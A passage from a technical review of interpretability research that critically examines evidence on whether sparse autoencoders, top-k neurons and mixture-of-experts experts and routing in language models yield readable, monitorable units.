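Researchers can also use the known neurons to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAEs are built on the assumption that their input is a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, which is exactly true of a top-k layer's output. Korznikov and colleagues gave an SAE the right number of total and active entries, then compared each true vector with the closest entry in the SAE's dictionary. The average cosine similarity was only 0.465. By a rough calculation, 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would give about 0.24. A transcoder reached 0.709 and did better than the SAE in every variation the researchers tried.

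*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were far rarer than others, as in real text, a top-k SAE recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly always the most common ones. These failures strengthen the case for building readable units into a model, because an SAE fitted afterwards can reconstruct activations well and still miss the units that produced them.

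### How far the interpretation scores can be trusted

The score of 0.866 is an average over 100 of the 40,960 neurons in a single model. The same average would result if 73 neurons had perfect descriptions and 27 had useless ones. Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons by hand and could describe all of them. That is encouraging, but even if 14 per cent of the model's neurons were unreadable, a sample of 20 would include none of them about one time in twenty. That would leave more than 5,000 neurons unexplained for an auditor who needs to account for the whole network.

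The descriptions are based on each neuron's strongest activations, but top-k activation does not remove all the weak ones. A neuron can be among the eight strongest on a token and still be far below its own maximum. The researchers' displays of the 20 neurons include activations at about a tenth of the maximum. For a neuron described as responding to the lesson at the end of a story, these weak activations fit the description well, occurring in phrases like "she learned that". Another neuron is strongly active on the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising, but its weak activations fall on "that", "it" and "in", often where nothing surprising is about to appear.

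The even split between active and silent examples also makes it hard to detect descriptions that are too broad, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists as one of two common failures. For example, the description "animals" could pass for a neuron that responds only to dogs.

People and language models are good at finding patterns in almost anything. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues with the language model BERT. Annotators found a pattern in the top examples for 80 per cent of the model's own coordinates and 82 per cent of random directions, but in only 14 per cent of random sets of sentences. When Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues held parts of an SAE at or near random values, its automated interpretation score was 0.87, almost the same as the 0.90 of a fully trained one. The Sparse Transformer avoids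 part of this problem because its neurons are the units the model computes with. Dense baselines scored badly on the same test, so a lenient judge does not fully explain the Sparse Transformer's high score. But the score may be high partly because any rarely active unit is easy to describe.

The larger uncertainty is whether the result would hold in a capable model. The five-layer model was trained on children's stories, which use a small vocabulary and a few stock plots, and Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that its neurons mostly track surface grammar, characters' states and narrative conventions. An overseer is more likely to care about concepts such as deception, which such a model probably doesn't represent. The models with hundreds of millions of parameters or more used other designs, lost a good deal of performance and were not given the same test. Top-k activation in the MLP layers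 also leaves the attention layers and the residual stream dense, so even a complete set of neuron descriptions would cover only part of the computation.

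## Whether neurons inside mixture-of-experts models have clearer meanings

Researchers have mostly tested top-k activation in small models, but many of the largest language models already use a mixture of experts (MoE). Developers chose this design to save computation. If it also gives neurons clearer meanings, overseers get that benefit without developers having to change how they build models.

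### How an MoE layer works

An MoE layer replaces one MLP with many separate ones, the experts. For each token, it takes the residual vector x and goes through four steps:

1. The router, usually a single matrix, computes a score for each expert from x.
2. The layer selects the experts with the highest scores, for example 8 out of 64.
3. A softmax turns the selected experts' scores into weights gᵢ that add up to 1.
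4. Each selected expert Eᵢ processes x as an ordinary MLP would, and the layer adds Σ gᵢEᵢ(x) to the residual stream.

If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the layer selects the top two, those two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The other two experts do not run.

As with top-k units, a few experts can receive most of the tokens early in training while the rest learn nothing. To prevent this, developers usually add a load-balancing loss, α·N·Σ fᵢPᵢ, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it, and α is a small constant. With four experts, N·Σ fᵢPᵢ is 1 when they are used equally and 4 when the router sends every token to the same expert with probability 1. The loss keeps all the experts in use, but it also discourages the router from reserving an expert for a rare topic, since that expert would receive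 less than an equal share of tokens.

OLMoE, an open model, has 64 experts of 1,024 neurons in each layer and selects 8 experts for each token. Such a layer is equivalent to a single MLP with 65,536 neurons, where each neuron's activation is multiplied by its expert's routing weight. For any token, 57,344 of those neurons are exactly zero. The design does not limit how many of the other 8,192 are active. Experts usually have smooth activation functions, so nearly all of their neurons are active to some degree, although *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) finds that most of these activations are very small. By comparison, only 8 neurons per layer were active in the top-k model of Korznikov and colleagues.

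Features can share neurons inside an expert just as they do in a dense layer, so any gain in readability has to come from how the router sorts tokens. If Korean text and HTTP requests go to different experts, no neuron in either expert has to respond to both.

### Superposition in toy mixtures

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this idea by adding a router to the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Each expert compresses the features into a few hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. In the main comparison, every network had 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions in total. One network was dense, and the others had 4 experts with 1 active, 10 with 2 active, or 20 with 5 active.

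The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and networks with more experts stored fewer. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that activating a smaller share of the experts reduces superposition. But the active share stayed between a fifth and a quarter in this comparison, so it tests the effect of dividing a network into more experts.

Their measure is also ambiguous. To average over experts, it weights each one and divides by the number of active experts, but the paper describes the weight both as the probability that an expert is used and as its average routing weight. The probabilities add up to the number of active experts, while the routing weights add up to 1. If the researchers used routing weights, the measure would fall by a factor of five with five active experts even if superposition had not changed. This would not affect the comparison between the dense network and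 the mixture with one active expert.

The dense network also reconstructed the features more accurately at every level of feature rarity, though the gap narrowed with more experts. Storing fewer features, as the mixture-of-experts models did, usually makes reconstruction less accurate.

Chaudhari and colleagues found that superposition appears gradually in mixture-of-experts models but abruptly in dense toy networks. They use "monosemantic" to mean that features overlap less, not that each feature has its own neuron. The hidden dimensions in their networks have no activation function, so a feature could be free of interference and still be spread over all of an expert's dimensions.

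The features each expert represented cleanly depended heavily on how the router was initialized. When the researchers set the router to send one particular feature to each expert, each expert learned to represent only its assigned feature, without superposition. When each expert started with five randomly chosen features, it cleanly represented only the most important one or two. The researchers then trained 100 larger networks from each of two starting points, giving 1,000 experts of ten dimensions each. From an ordinary random start, 461 experts represented no feature cleanly, and the average was 0.7 features per expert. Assigning features to experts at the start raised the average to only 1.0. When all features were equally important, the experts put every feature in superposition. Routing alone therefore left most of an expert's capacity used for features in superposition, even in a setting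 much simpler than language.

### Single neurons in large models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the effect in real language models by comparing six MoE models with six dense ones. They used k-sparse probes, which detect a concept from at most k neurons. The 58 concepts covered parts of speech, LaTeX (a typesetting language), computer code and simple properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it. They trained probes using 1 to 64 neurons on three quarters of the tokens and tested them on the rest. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and is at most 1.

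In the MoE models, probes that used one neuron often scored nearly perfectly. Dense models with a similar number of active parameters did much worse with one neuron and caught up only as the probes used more neurons. The MoE advantage appeared in all four categories of concept and grew as models activated a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral-8x7B, which activates a quarter of its experts, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6 per cent.

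An MoE model has more total parameters than a dense model with the same number of active ones, which might explain its advantage. To test this, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE, which uses 1 billion of its roughly 7 billion parameters per token, with the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion. OLMoE still did significantly better, and they consider this strong evidence that sparse routing is responsible.

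### What the probes leave open

The method favours MoE models in two ways that the OLMo comparison does not correct for. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues report the best result from any layer and, in an MoE model, from any expert. They also test each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it.

For a given number of neurons, the reported score is the best of 32 probes for OLMo-7B, 256 for Mixtral, 1,024 for OLMoE and 6,144 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which gives the MoE models many more chances to score well. Ranking the six MoE models by number of probes gives almost the same order as ranking them by the share of experts they activate, so having more probes to choose from could partly explain the apparent effect of sparser routing.

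The MoE probes are also noisier, because each expert sees only some of the tokens. An average Qwen3 expert would receive about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, of which 78 would be used for testing. Suppose every probe in both kinds of model had a true accuracy of 85 per cent. The best of 6,144 probes tested on 78 tokens would typically score about 97 per cent, while the best of 32 tested on 1,250 tokens would score about 87 per cent. Chance alone would produce a ten-point gap. The actual effect of chance is probably smaller, since most experts have no good neuron for a given concept and can't get the top score by luck. But Herbst and colleagues do not describe a separate set of tokens for choosing the best expert.

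Testing each expert only on the tokens routed to it can also raise the score, even if no neuron responds to the property. Suppose the router sends an expert mostly tokens with the property, so that 90 per cent of its test examples are positive. A probe that always predicted the property would have an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on an even split. Unless the researchers rebalanced the examples after filtering, which they do not mention, picking the highest-scoring expert would favour those with mostly positive examples.

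The filter also hides missed cases. If an expert receives a quarter of all closing brackets and one of its neurons detects exactly those brackets, the neuron's F1 is 1 on the routed tokens. Over all tokens, it finds only a quarter of the brackets, so its F1 is 0.4. Someone who wanted to monitor closing brackets would also need to find the neurons in other experts that detect the rest.

The filter is defensible because a neuron in an unselected expert contributes nothing, and an overseer can see which experts the router selected. But the score then reflects how well the router and the neuron together separate the concept. A fairer test would score each neuron on every token, counting its activation as zero when its expert does not run, and would choose the best neuron on separate data.

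Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) address part of the problem in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*. They used similar probes for 20 kinds of user preference, such as a formal style, and measured balanced accuracy, on which always answering "yes" scores only 0.5. MoE models still did better than dense models of similar active size, including when the probe used a single neuron, so an uneven mix of positive and negative examples cannot fully explain their advantage. They also had far more tokens, about 50,000 with each preference and as many without, though these came from only about 100 queries. They still tested only routed tokens and chose the best expert by its score on the test data.

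The 58 successful probes would also identify at most 58 useful neurons, out of about a million MLP neurons in OLMoE. Those neurons could still respond to things that the probes' counterexamples did not include. The evidence makes it likely that MoE models have more neurons dedicated to simple concepts, but an overseer can't use it to judge whether a neuron picked at random has a clear meaning.

### Labels for whole experts

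Herbst and colleagues also tried to describe whole experts instead of neurons, which would leave far fewer units to interpret. OLMoE, for example, has 1,024 experts. They ran 2 million tokens of text through three models. For each expert, they found the 40 short passages in which it made its largest single contributions to the residual stream. The language model Gemini 3 Flash read 20 of these passages, along with the tokens that the expert promoted, and wrote a one-sentence label. It then used the label to pick out 10 more of the expert's passages from a set that also contained 10 from other experts.

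Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9. The labels tend to describe narrow tasks rather than subjects. One OLMoE expert promotes the brackets that close LaTeX expressions, and one in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran. The researchers also sorted the vocabulary into anywhere from 10 to 5,000 groups and found that late experts' outputs were most distinctive with 5,000. They took this as further evidence that experts handle narrow tasks, but it is weaker than it seems, because merging groups can only hide differences, so the finest grouping would tend to score highest anyway.

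The labels describe experts at their most active. An average OLMoE expert would process 250,000 of the 2 million tokens, but both its label and the test of that label come from the 40 passages where its contribution is strongest. The expert could behave quite differently the rest of the time. *RouterInterp* (2026) finds that the features that predict an expert's selection fall into about 11 separate clusters.

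Some labels failed even on the strongest passages. One expert was labelled as predicting the second half of common abbreviations, because 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.". But the expert also completed "j" to "jungle" and "N" to "Nissen", and was active on drive letters in file paths. Several other labels were also too narrow, matching only the expert's passages but missing 80 to 90 per cent of them.

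To check that the labels reflect what experts do, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences from the labels alone. For example, an expert labelled as completing idioms should promote "room" after "the elephant in the". They tested 30 OLMoE experts with 20 sentences each. In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor to the target word or among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not select it 80 per cent of the time.

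OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts, so ranking in the top eight often means little more than being selected. An expert chosen at random would be left out 87.5 per cent of the time, so the 80 per cent figure for control sentences does not indicate unusual selectivity. However, the router consistently selected the experts on matching sentences, which shows that the labels can predict routing in new text. The researchers measured each expert's contribution without removing the expert, so the test does not show what the model would do without it.

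### Monet and its 262,144 experts

If experts mix topics because there are too few of them, a model with many more might not. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, built language models with 262,144 experts per layer. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so they built each expert from two shared parts. In one version, expert (i, j) combines the input weights Uᵢ with the output weights Vⱼ:

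Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ·σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ,

where bᵢ and cⱼ are biases. With 512 choices for each part, there are 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations. A second version divides each expert's neurons into two halves and combines those instead. Training includes one extra loss that spreads use evenly across the parts and another that rewards the router for choosing confidently.

There are far more experts than neurons. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, each input part has 16 neurons, so a layer has 8,192 neurons, which is normal for a model of that size. Each neuron belongs to 512 experts. As in the pair code, each unit alone could have many meanings, so readable experts would not imply readable neurons.

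Park and colleagues trained Monet models and dense models of nearly equal size on the same 100 billion tokens. On eight benchmarks without worked examples, the better version of Monet averaged 47.8 per cent at 1.4 billion parameters, compared with 48.4 for the dense model. At about 4 billion parameters, the averages were 51.1 and 52.0. With five worked examples in the prompt, the gap at the larger size was 1.7 points.

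Park and colleagues' direct evidence that the experts are readable consists of selected examples, and they acknowledge that they have no quantitative measurement. Some examples are convincing, such as an expert that responds to the names of US states, but others are less so. The researchers label one expert "Bay Areas" and contrast it with another that responds to "Bayesian", but seven of the ten tokens they list for the first are "Water", in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority". The label is wrong, though the expert may well have a single meaning, perhaps regional public bodies.

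Removing experts gave firmer results. In a version of Monet trained on code, Park and colleagues counted an expert as belonging to a programming language if its routing probability for that language was at least twice that for any other. Removing the Python experts lowered the share of Python problems solved within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, while results in five other languages fell by 1.1 points on average. About 11 per cent of all experts belonged to JavaScript, three times as many as belonged to Python, but removing them lowered the JavaScript result by only 9.1 points. Routing probability is evidently a poor guide to how much the model depends on an expert for a given language.

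They did the same for 14 academic subjects. Accuracy usually fell most in the targeted subject, by up to 5.5 points, and usually changed little in the others. These losses are sizeable, since the model originally answered only 35 per cent of the questions correctly and guessing gives 25 per cent. In OLMoE, no expert met the two-to-one criterion for any subject. That fits the finding of Herbst and colleagues that ordinary experts specialise in narrow tasks, and it suggests that having many more experts makes subjects easier to isolate. But each removal in Monet involved thousands of experts, so the result shows that groups of experts are specialised and does not establish what any single expert means.

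### MoE-X and sparsity inside experts

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* addresses the problem that neurons inside a selected expert do not activate sparsely. Its model, MoE-X, has ReLU experts and a router that favors experts with few active neurons. Running every expert to count its active neurons would lose the computational savings of an MoE, so the router estimates the number. The estimate assumes an expert's weights are drawn from a normal distribution, which makes each neuron's input approximately normal too, with a mean μ and standard deviation s that the router can calculate with little computation. The expected number of active neurons is D·Φ(μ/s), where D is the number of neurons in the expert and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With 2,048 neurons, an expert with μ/s = −1 would have about 325 active and one with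 μ/s = −2 about 47, so the router would favor the second.

Both changes made activity sparser. With the smooth function GELU and two of eight experts selected, models trained on chess games activated an average of 4,091 of the 4,096 available neurons. ReLU reduced this to 313, and the new router reduced it to 166.

The chess models also provide a fairer test than the probes did, because a neuron counts as zero in the scores whenever its expert is not selected. Coverage again depends on the best single neuron for each fact about the board, and reconstruction depends on how much of the board can be recovered from the reliable neurons together. All the models in the table have the same number of active parameters.

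| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, better version | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Switch (an ordinary MoE) | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The ordinary MoE beat the dense models on both scores, which supports the direction of Herbst and colleagues' result. Monet scored below the dense GELU model, though this may be partly because the test examined its shared neurons rather than its experts. ReLU greatly improved reconstruction inside experts but lowered both scores in a dense model.

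Much of the mixtures' advantage could still come from width. The two standard mixtures have 16,384 neurons in the tested layer and the dense models have 4,096, so the mixtures have four times as many candidates for the best neuron. In a preliminary experiment by the same researchers, coverage rose steadily as they widened a dense model, reaching 0.53 with 8,192 neurons. That is higher than the coverage of any mixture in the table, although the training may not have been comparable.

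MoE-X also had an advantage because its experts began as copies of an already trained dense layer. When the researchers trained it from scratch, its reconstruction score was only 0.657, below the 0.674 of a dense model trained for longer. They argue that this comparison is unfair to MoE-X, since each expert is trained on only a quarter of the tokens. Even so, a developer who trained this architecture from scratch should not expect the score of 0.840.

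On ordinary text, the larger MoE-X had a perplexity of 14.8, compared with 17.2 for a dense model and 15.4 for an ordinary MoE (lower is better). The ordinary MoE is the more informative comparison, because the dense model had about a third fewer active parameters. That comparison suggests that the changes did little or no harm to performance. At the smaller size, MoE-X was slightly worse than the ordinary MoE, at 19.4 compared with 18.4.

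The researchers then drew 1,000 neurons at random and had a language model describe them and predict their activity. They sampled active examples evenly across activation strengths, which avoids the bias towards strong activations in most such tests. The smaller MoE-X scored about as well as a sparse autoencoder fitted to the dense model GPT-2, and the larger one scored better. This is the best evidence so far that typical neurons in an MoE can be readable, but few neurons are active inside each MoE-X expert, unlike in ordinary MoE models.

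## Whether experts and routing decisions can be explained

An MoE model has far fewer experts than neurons. The open model gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers of 32 experts, or 768 in total. At two minutes each, one person could review them all in about 26 hours. An overseer can also easily record which experts the router selects as the model runs. If each expert had a definite function, this record would give a rough outline of the computation. The record's value depends on what makes the router select an expert and on what that expert contributes.

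### One subject or several unrelated ones

*RouterInterp* sets out two accounts of how experts specialise. Text contains many more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so every expert has to handle several. On the domain account, an expert's topics all belong to one coherent subject, such as medical text. On the superposition account, they are unrelated, like the features that activate a polysemantic neuron. If the domain account is right, an overseer who sees the medical expert running learns that the text is probably medical, whereas under superposition the text could be about anatomy, C++ code or recipes.

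Unrelated topics may share an expert because this reduces interference. Features that share neurons cause errors mainly when they are present together. If two features each appear on 5 per cent of tokens, independently, they appear together on 0.25 per cent. If one is present half the time that the other is, as might be true of anatomy and disease, they appear together on 2.5 per cent. A router can therefore avoid much of this interference by sending related topics to different experts. But related topics may also need the same processing, which one shared expert could do with fewer neurons than two separate experts. *RouterInterp* does not establish whether experts group tokens by their content or by the processing they need.

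Load balancing may have the same effect. Suppose a training batch covers only four subjects and a layer has 32 experts. To give every expert an equal share, the router must spread each subject over about eight experts. The next batch covers other subjects, which the router must spread over the same experts, so each expert ends up with pieces of many subjects. This pressure is strongest when batches are small. OLMoE's batches hold 4 million tokens, which probably cover a wide range of subjects. The argument is therefore weaker for OLMoE, unless training balances the load over smaller parts of each batch.

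### What predicts the router's choice

*RouterInterp* tested the two accounts by using SAEs to break the residual stream of OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b into features. For each expert, it found the 20 features that did most to raise the expert's score above the level needed for selection. It then used a language model to describe these features and grouped the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

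If an expert served a single domain, its 20 features should fall into one cluster. In the deepest layer tested, they fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Features scattered at random over 50 equal clusters would fall into about 16.6 on average (50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰)). The experts are therefore more coherent than random sets of features, but far from having a single theme.

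The scale's requirement of a single cluster is too strict, because a genuine medical expert could have features in separate clusters for anatomy, drugs and hospital records. Its figure for chance is probably too high, because real clusters differ in size and random features would then occupy fewer of them. The method also assigns each feature to at most one expert. If several experts handle the same subject, this rule divides the subject's features among them and may leave each with a more mixed set than it actually uses.

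In a second test, which did not use clusters, the researchers ran about 10 million tokens through gpt-oss-20b from 16 kinds of source, including legal texts, code and scientific papers. For some experts, one source was strongly overrepresented, but most received tokens from each source at or below its share of the whole. This is evidence against experts specializing in broad subjects, but not against their specializing in things like punctuation or verb endings, which occur in every source.

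Other researchers have found experts that favour particular languages, or whose removal turns refusals on or off. *RouterInterp* points out that such results show only that an expert takes part in a behaviour, and the expert may do many other things.

### How well a description predicts routing

A description of an expert with several unrelated topics can still be accurate if it lists them all. The *RouterInterp* method takes 45 features for each expert and gives a language model two sets of passages for each feature. The feature is active in both sets, but the router selects the expert in only one. The language model compares the sets and writes a description of when the router selects the expert. For one randomly chosen expert in gpt-oss-20b, the description covers words for bruises and other injuries, code and technical notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such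 as diodes.

A second language model then used each description to judge which of 100 new passages contained tokens routed to the expert; 15 did. The average F1 was 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. Lists of the tokens most often routed to each expert scored 0.30 and 0.34. Answering "yes" to every passage would score 0.26, so the token lists were barely better than that on gpt-oss-20b.

A score of 0.49 is still too low for most monitoring. Average precision and recall on gpt-oss-20b were about 0.47 and 0.64, so an overseer using a typical description would identify about 10 of the 15 positive passages and wrongly flag about 11 of the other 85. The test is also easier than real monitoring in one respect, because the expert is never selected anywhere in the negative passages. An average expert handles one token in eight, so an overseer would usually need to tell apart tokens within the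 same passage. Increasing the description from 25 features to 45 added about 90 tokens and raised the score by only 0.03.

The language model probably did not cause the low scores. In a small check, it agreed with human raters on 86 per cent of examples, while the raters agreed with each other on 81 per cent. Given all the active features, a simple classifier predicted individual routing decisions with an F1 of 0.73 in the middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, although this ranged from 0.44 to 0.79 across layers. The tests differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that routing is easier to predict from the features than to describe in words.

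The same researchers tested the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues, who had concluded that experts specialise in narrow tasks. The method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, where the labels of 19 per cent of experts scored exactly zero. Most labels had scored above 0.8 in the original test, which was easier because it used only the passages that activated each expert most strongly. Labels that fit an expert at its most active evidently do little to predict when the router selects it.

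### Routing follows the geometry of hidden states

Routing may be hard to describe because the router has no categories of its own. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the fact that a standard router computes its scores by multiplying a token's hidden state h (the normalised residual vector that enters the layer) by a matrix P. Two tokens' scores differ by P(h₁ − h₂), so tokens with close hidden states get close scores, and the router usually selects similar experts for them. Any specialisation therefore comes from how the rest of the model arranges its hidden states.

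Tokens with very different hidden states can also go to the same experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each router turns 2,048 numbers into 128 scores, so a hidden state can change in at least 1,920 independent directions without affecting any score. In five models, Wang and colleagues found that similar hidden states led to similar expert use, but that very different hidden states could too. They nevertheless call similar hidden states both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, though their measurements support only "sufficient". Two tokens with the same routing may therefore have little in common that an overseer could rely on.

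Their analysis also explains load balancing more exactly. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of a shared part μ and a part specific to the token. If Pμ is (3, 0, 0, 0), the shared part raises the first expert's score on every token, so that expert is overused. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified loss and small scores, that balancing pushes the entries of Pμ towards equality, and equal entries don't affect which experts are selected. If a batch consists mostly of medical text, the shared part includes whatever marks text as medical, and balancing trains the router not to use it. They suggest that this is why models lose their specialisation when training balances the load over small batches.

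They found signs of this suppression in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, but not in Trinity-Mini, which balances its experts without one. The two models were also trained with different algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

In another experiment, the researchers ran 60 models' solutions to 30 mathematics competition problems through three MoE models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together accounted for 80 per cent of the routing. When different models had solved the same problem, the lists overlapped by about 60 per cent (experts on both lists as a share of those on either). The overlap was about the same when one model had solved different problems, and much higher when one model had solved the same problem twice. Which model wrote a solution therefore affected routing about as much as which problem it solved.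 But all the texts were solutions to competition mathematics problems, so the result does not show that routing ignores subject matter in general. The three MoE models did tend to use different experts for general web text and mathematical text.

Routing can also change between reading a prompt and generating an answer. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts to read a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. When Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, the loss on prompts rose by less than 10 per cent. Once the model was generating an answer, however, its expert use diverged from that for the Wimbledon passage, and the removed experts mattered a great deal. A comparable model without long reasoning did not show this effect, so it may be specific to models like gpt-oss-20b. Still, expert descriptions based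 on existing text, such as those in *RouterInterp*, may not hold while a model reasons.

### What an expert contributes

A selected expert may do very little. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, therefore measured contributions instead of selections, in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained an SAE on each layer's output, which is a weighted sum of the outputs of the selected experts. Before the SAE discards its weaker entries, the value of entry i is

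fᵢ = Σⱼ gⱼ(wᵢ·uⱼ) + bᵢ,

where uⱼ is the output of expert j, gⱼ is its routing weight, and wᵢ and bᵢ are the SAE's weights and bias for that entry. Each term in the sum is one expert's exact contribution. If three experts contribute 6, 1.5 and 0.5, their shares are 75, 19 and 6 per cent.

Contributions were much more concentrated than routing weights. In layer 30, the largest routing weight among the eight selected experts averaged 0.23, but the largest contributor to an active feature supplied an average of 51 per cent of the total. Zhuo and colleagues say that an expert "dominates" a feature if its average share is at least 20 per cent, a generous definition that allows up to five dominant experts per feature. Even so, between 57 and 62 per cent of features had exactly one dominant expert.

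The features that an expert dominates often share a recognisable theme. For layer 30, a language model judged that 86.7 per cent of one expert's sampled features concerned Java development, compared with 1.9 per cent of features from the other experts. The figures were 78.6 and 3.5 per cent for a front-end web expert, and 78.1 and 2.0 per cent for a geometry expert. The theme was less consistent for an arithmetic and polynomials expert, at 59.1 and 6.7 per cent. These themes are narrower than "code" or "mathematics", and Zhuo and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in fine-grained ways that people can interpret.

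They chose these four experts as illustrations, but at least a dozen of their 128 labels join themes with no obvious connection, such as "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", "Python competitive programming and Star Wars" and "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics". The labelling instructions also hide some of this mixing, because they limit each label to nine words and require the language model to drop lighter themes that do not fit. The SAE for this layer left 25 per cent of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, so the labels omit whatever the experts contribute to that part.

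These results conflict with *RouterInterp* less than the titles and summaries suggest. One method examines when the router selects an expert, and the other examines which features the expert then drives. The router could select the Java expert for many kinds of text while the expert contributes strongly only to Java. The models also differ. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and gpt-oss-20b has 32, so each Qwen3 expert has fewer topics to cover. The results still conflict on how many experts have one theme. Two tests would help settle this: counting clusters among the features that each Qwen3 expert dominates, and removing an expert to see whether mainly those features weaken. Zhuo and colleagues propose the removal test but did not run it.

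An expert that handles several subjects can contain specialised neurons. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that neurons specific to a domain are concentrated in certain experts, though these experts also serve other domains. For a given domain, the router tended to choose experts with a larger share of that domain's neurons, but the median rank correlations were only 0.37 to 0.67. Routing records are therefore an imperfect guide to where the specialised neurons are.

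### Experts with a single neuron

Smaller experts should have room for fewer topics. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) made experts as small as possible in a language model of about 80 million parameters trained on Wikipedia articles. Each of the model's eight layers has 1,024 experts, and each expert is in effect a single neuron. It reads the hidden state h along one direction, u, and writes along one direction, v. Its output is v·σ(u·h), where σ is a smooth activation function. The router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose positions are closest in direction to the token's.

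Each of these experts has one input direction and one output direction, but it can still respond to unrelated things, as most neurons in ordinary models do. Ternovtsii and Bilak call the experts monosemantic by construction, yet they judged about 65 per cent of them to be moderately polysemantic after examining the ten words that each promotes most. About 15 per cent were clear specialists, for example in European capitals or in words such as "before" and "after". Another 8 per cent turned one kind of input into another, such as verb stems into endings, and 12 per cent absorbed very common tokens and stray symbols.

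The clearly specialised experts affected the output as their labels implied. Pushing the router towards an expert for words about time raised the probability of such words on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321 per cent. Blocking a single expert lowered the probability of time words by 34 per cent in one case and of geographic words by 23 per cent in another. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected those experts on the test prompts.

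The control for these tests was weak. Blocking a random expert changed nothing, but the router selects only about a dozen of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so a random one would usually have been idle. A better control would have blocked a different expert that was in use. Researchers could steer models with an ordinary linear router to a comparable degree, so the main benefit of the geometric design is that they can inspect experts' positions directly.

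### Where experts write

Even if the router separates topics cleanly, an ordinary MoE layer mixes them again when it adds up the experts' outputs. Suppose the layer adds a vector with four entries to the residual stream. If two selected experts produce (2, 1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 3, 0), each with a weight of 0.5, the layer's output is (0.5, 1, 1.5, −0.5). The first entry combines 1 from the first expert and −0.5 from the second, and nobody can recover those numbers from the sum.

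In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) removed this overlap with a rule they call "read all, write disjoint". Every selected expert reads the whole residual vector but writes only to its own fixed part of the output. In their language models, each layer has 768 experts and 768 output coordinates, one per expert. For each token, the router selects 38 experts, each of which passes the input through eight hidden neurons and returns one number. The other 730 coordinates are zero. In the example above, the first expert might write 1 to the first coordinate and the second expert 1.5 to the third, giving (1, 0, 1.5, 0).

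A test on artificial data separates the effect of routing from the effect of this rule, and shows that informative routing does not guarantee readable outputs. Each example had one of 32 hidden causes, which the models had to infer in order to predict a string of bits. In both a standard MoE and a Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE), the choice of experts carried about 3.0 of a possible 3.5 nats of information about the cause, and the two models were equally accurate. But individual output coordinates tracked fewer causes in MoWE, and deleting one expert's part of the output harmed predictions for a narrower set of causes.

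For language, Mankash and colleagues trained two 19-layer models of each kind on 10 billion tokens of science text and code. They tested readability on one model of each kind, using 100 coordinates per layer. A language model described each coordinate from 20 passages on which that coordinate was most active, then rated how well the description fitted 20 others. To penalise vague descriptions, the researchers also rated how well a description of a different coordinate fitted the same passages. The score is (r − q)/(1 − q), where r is the rating for the right description and q is the rating for the wrong one. They repeated the test after a random rotation, which replaces the coordinates with arbitrary directions in the same space.

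| Model | Loss on held-out text | Readability of coordinates | Readability after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Standard MoE | 2.22 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| MoWE | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 |

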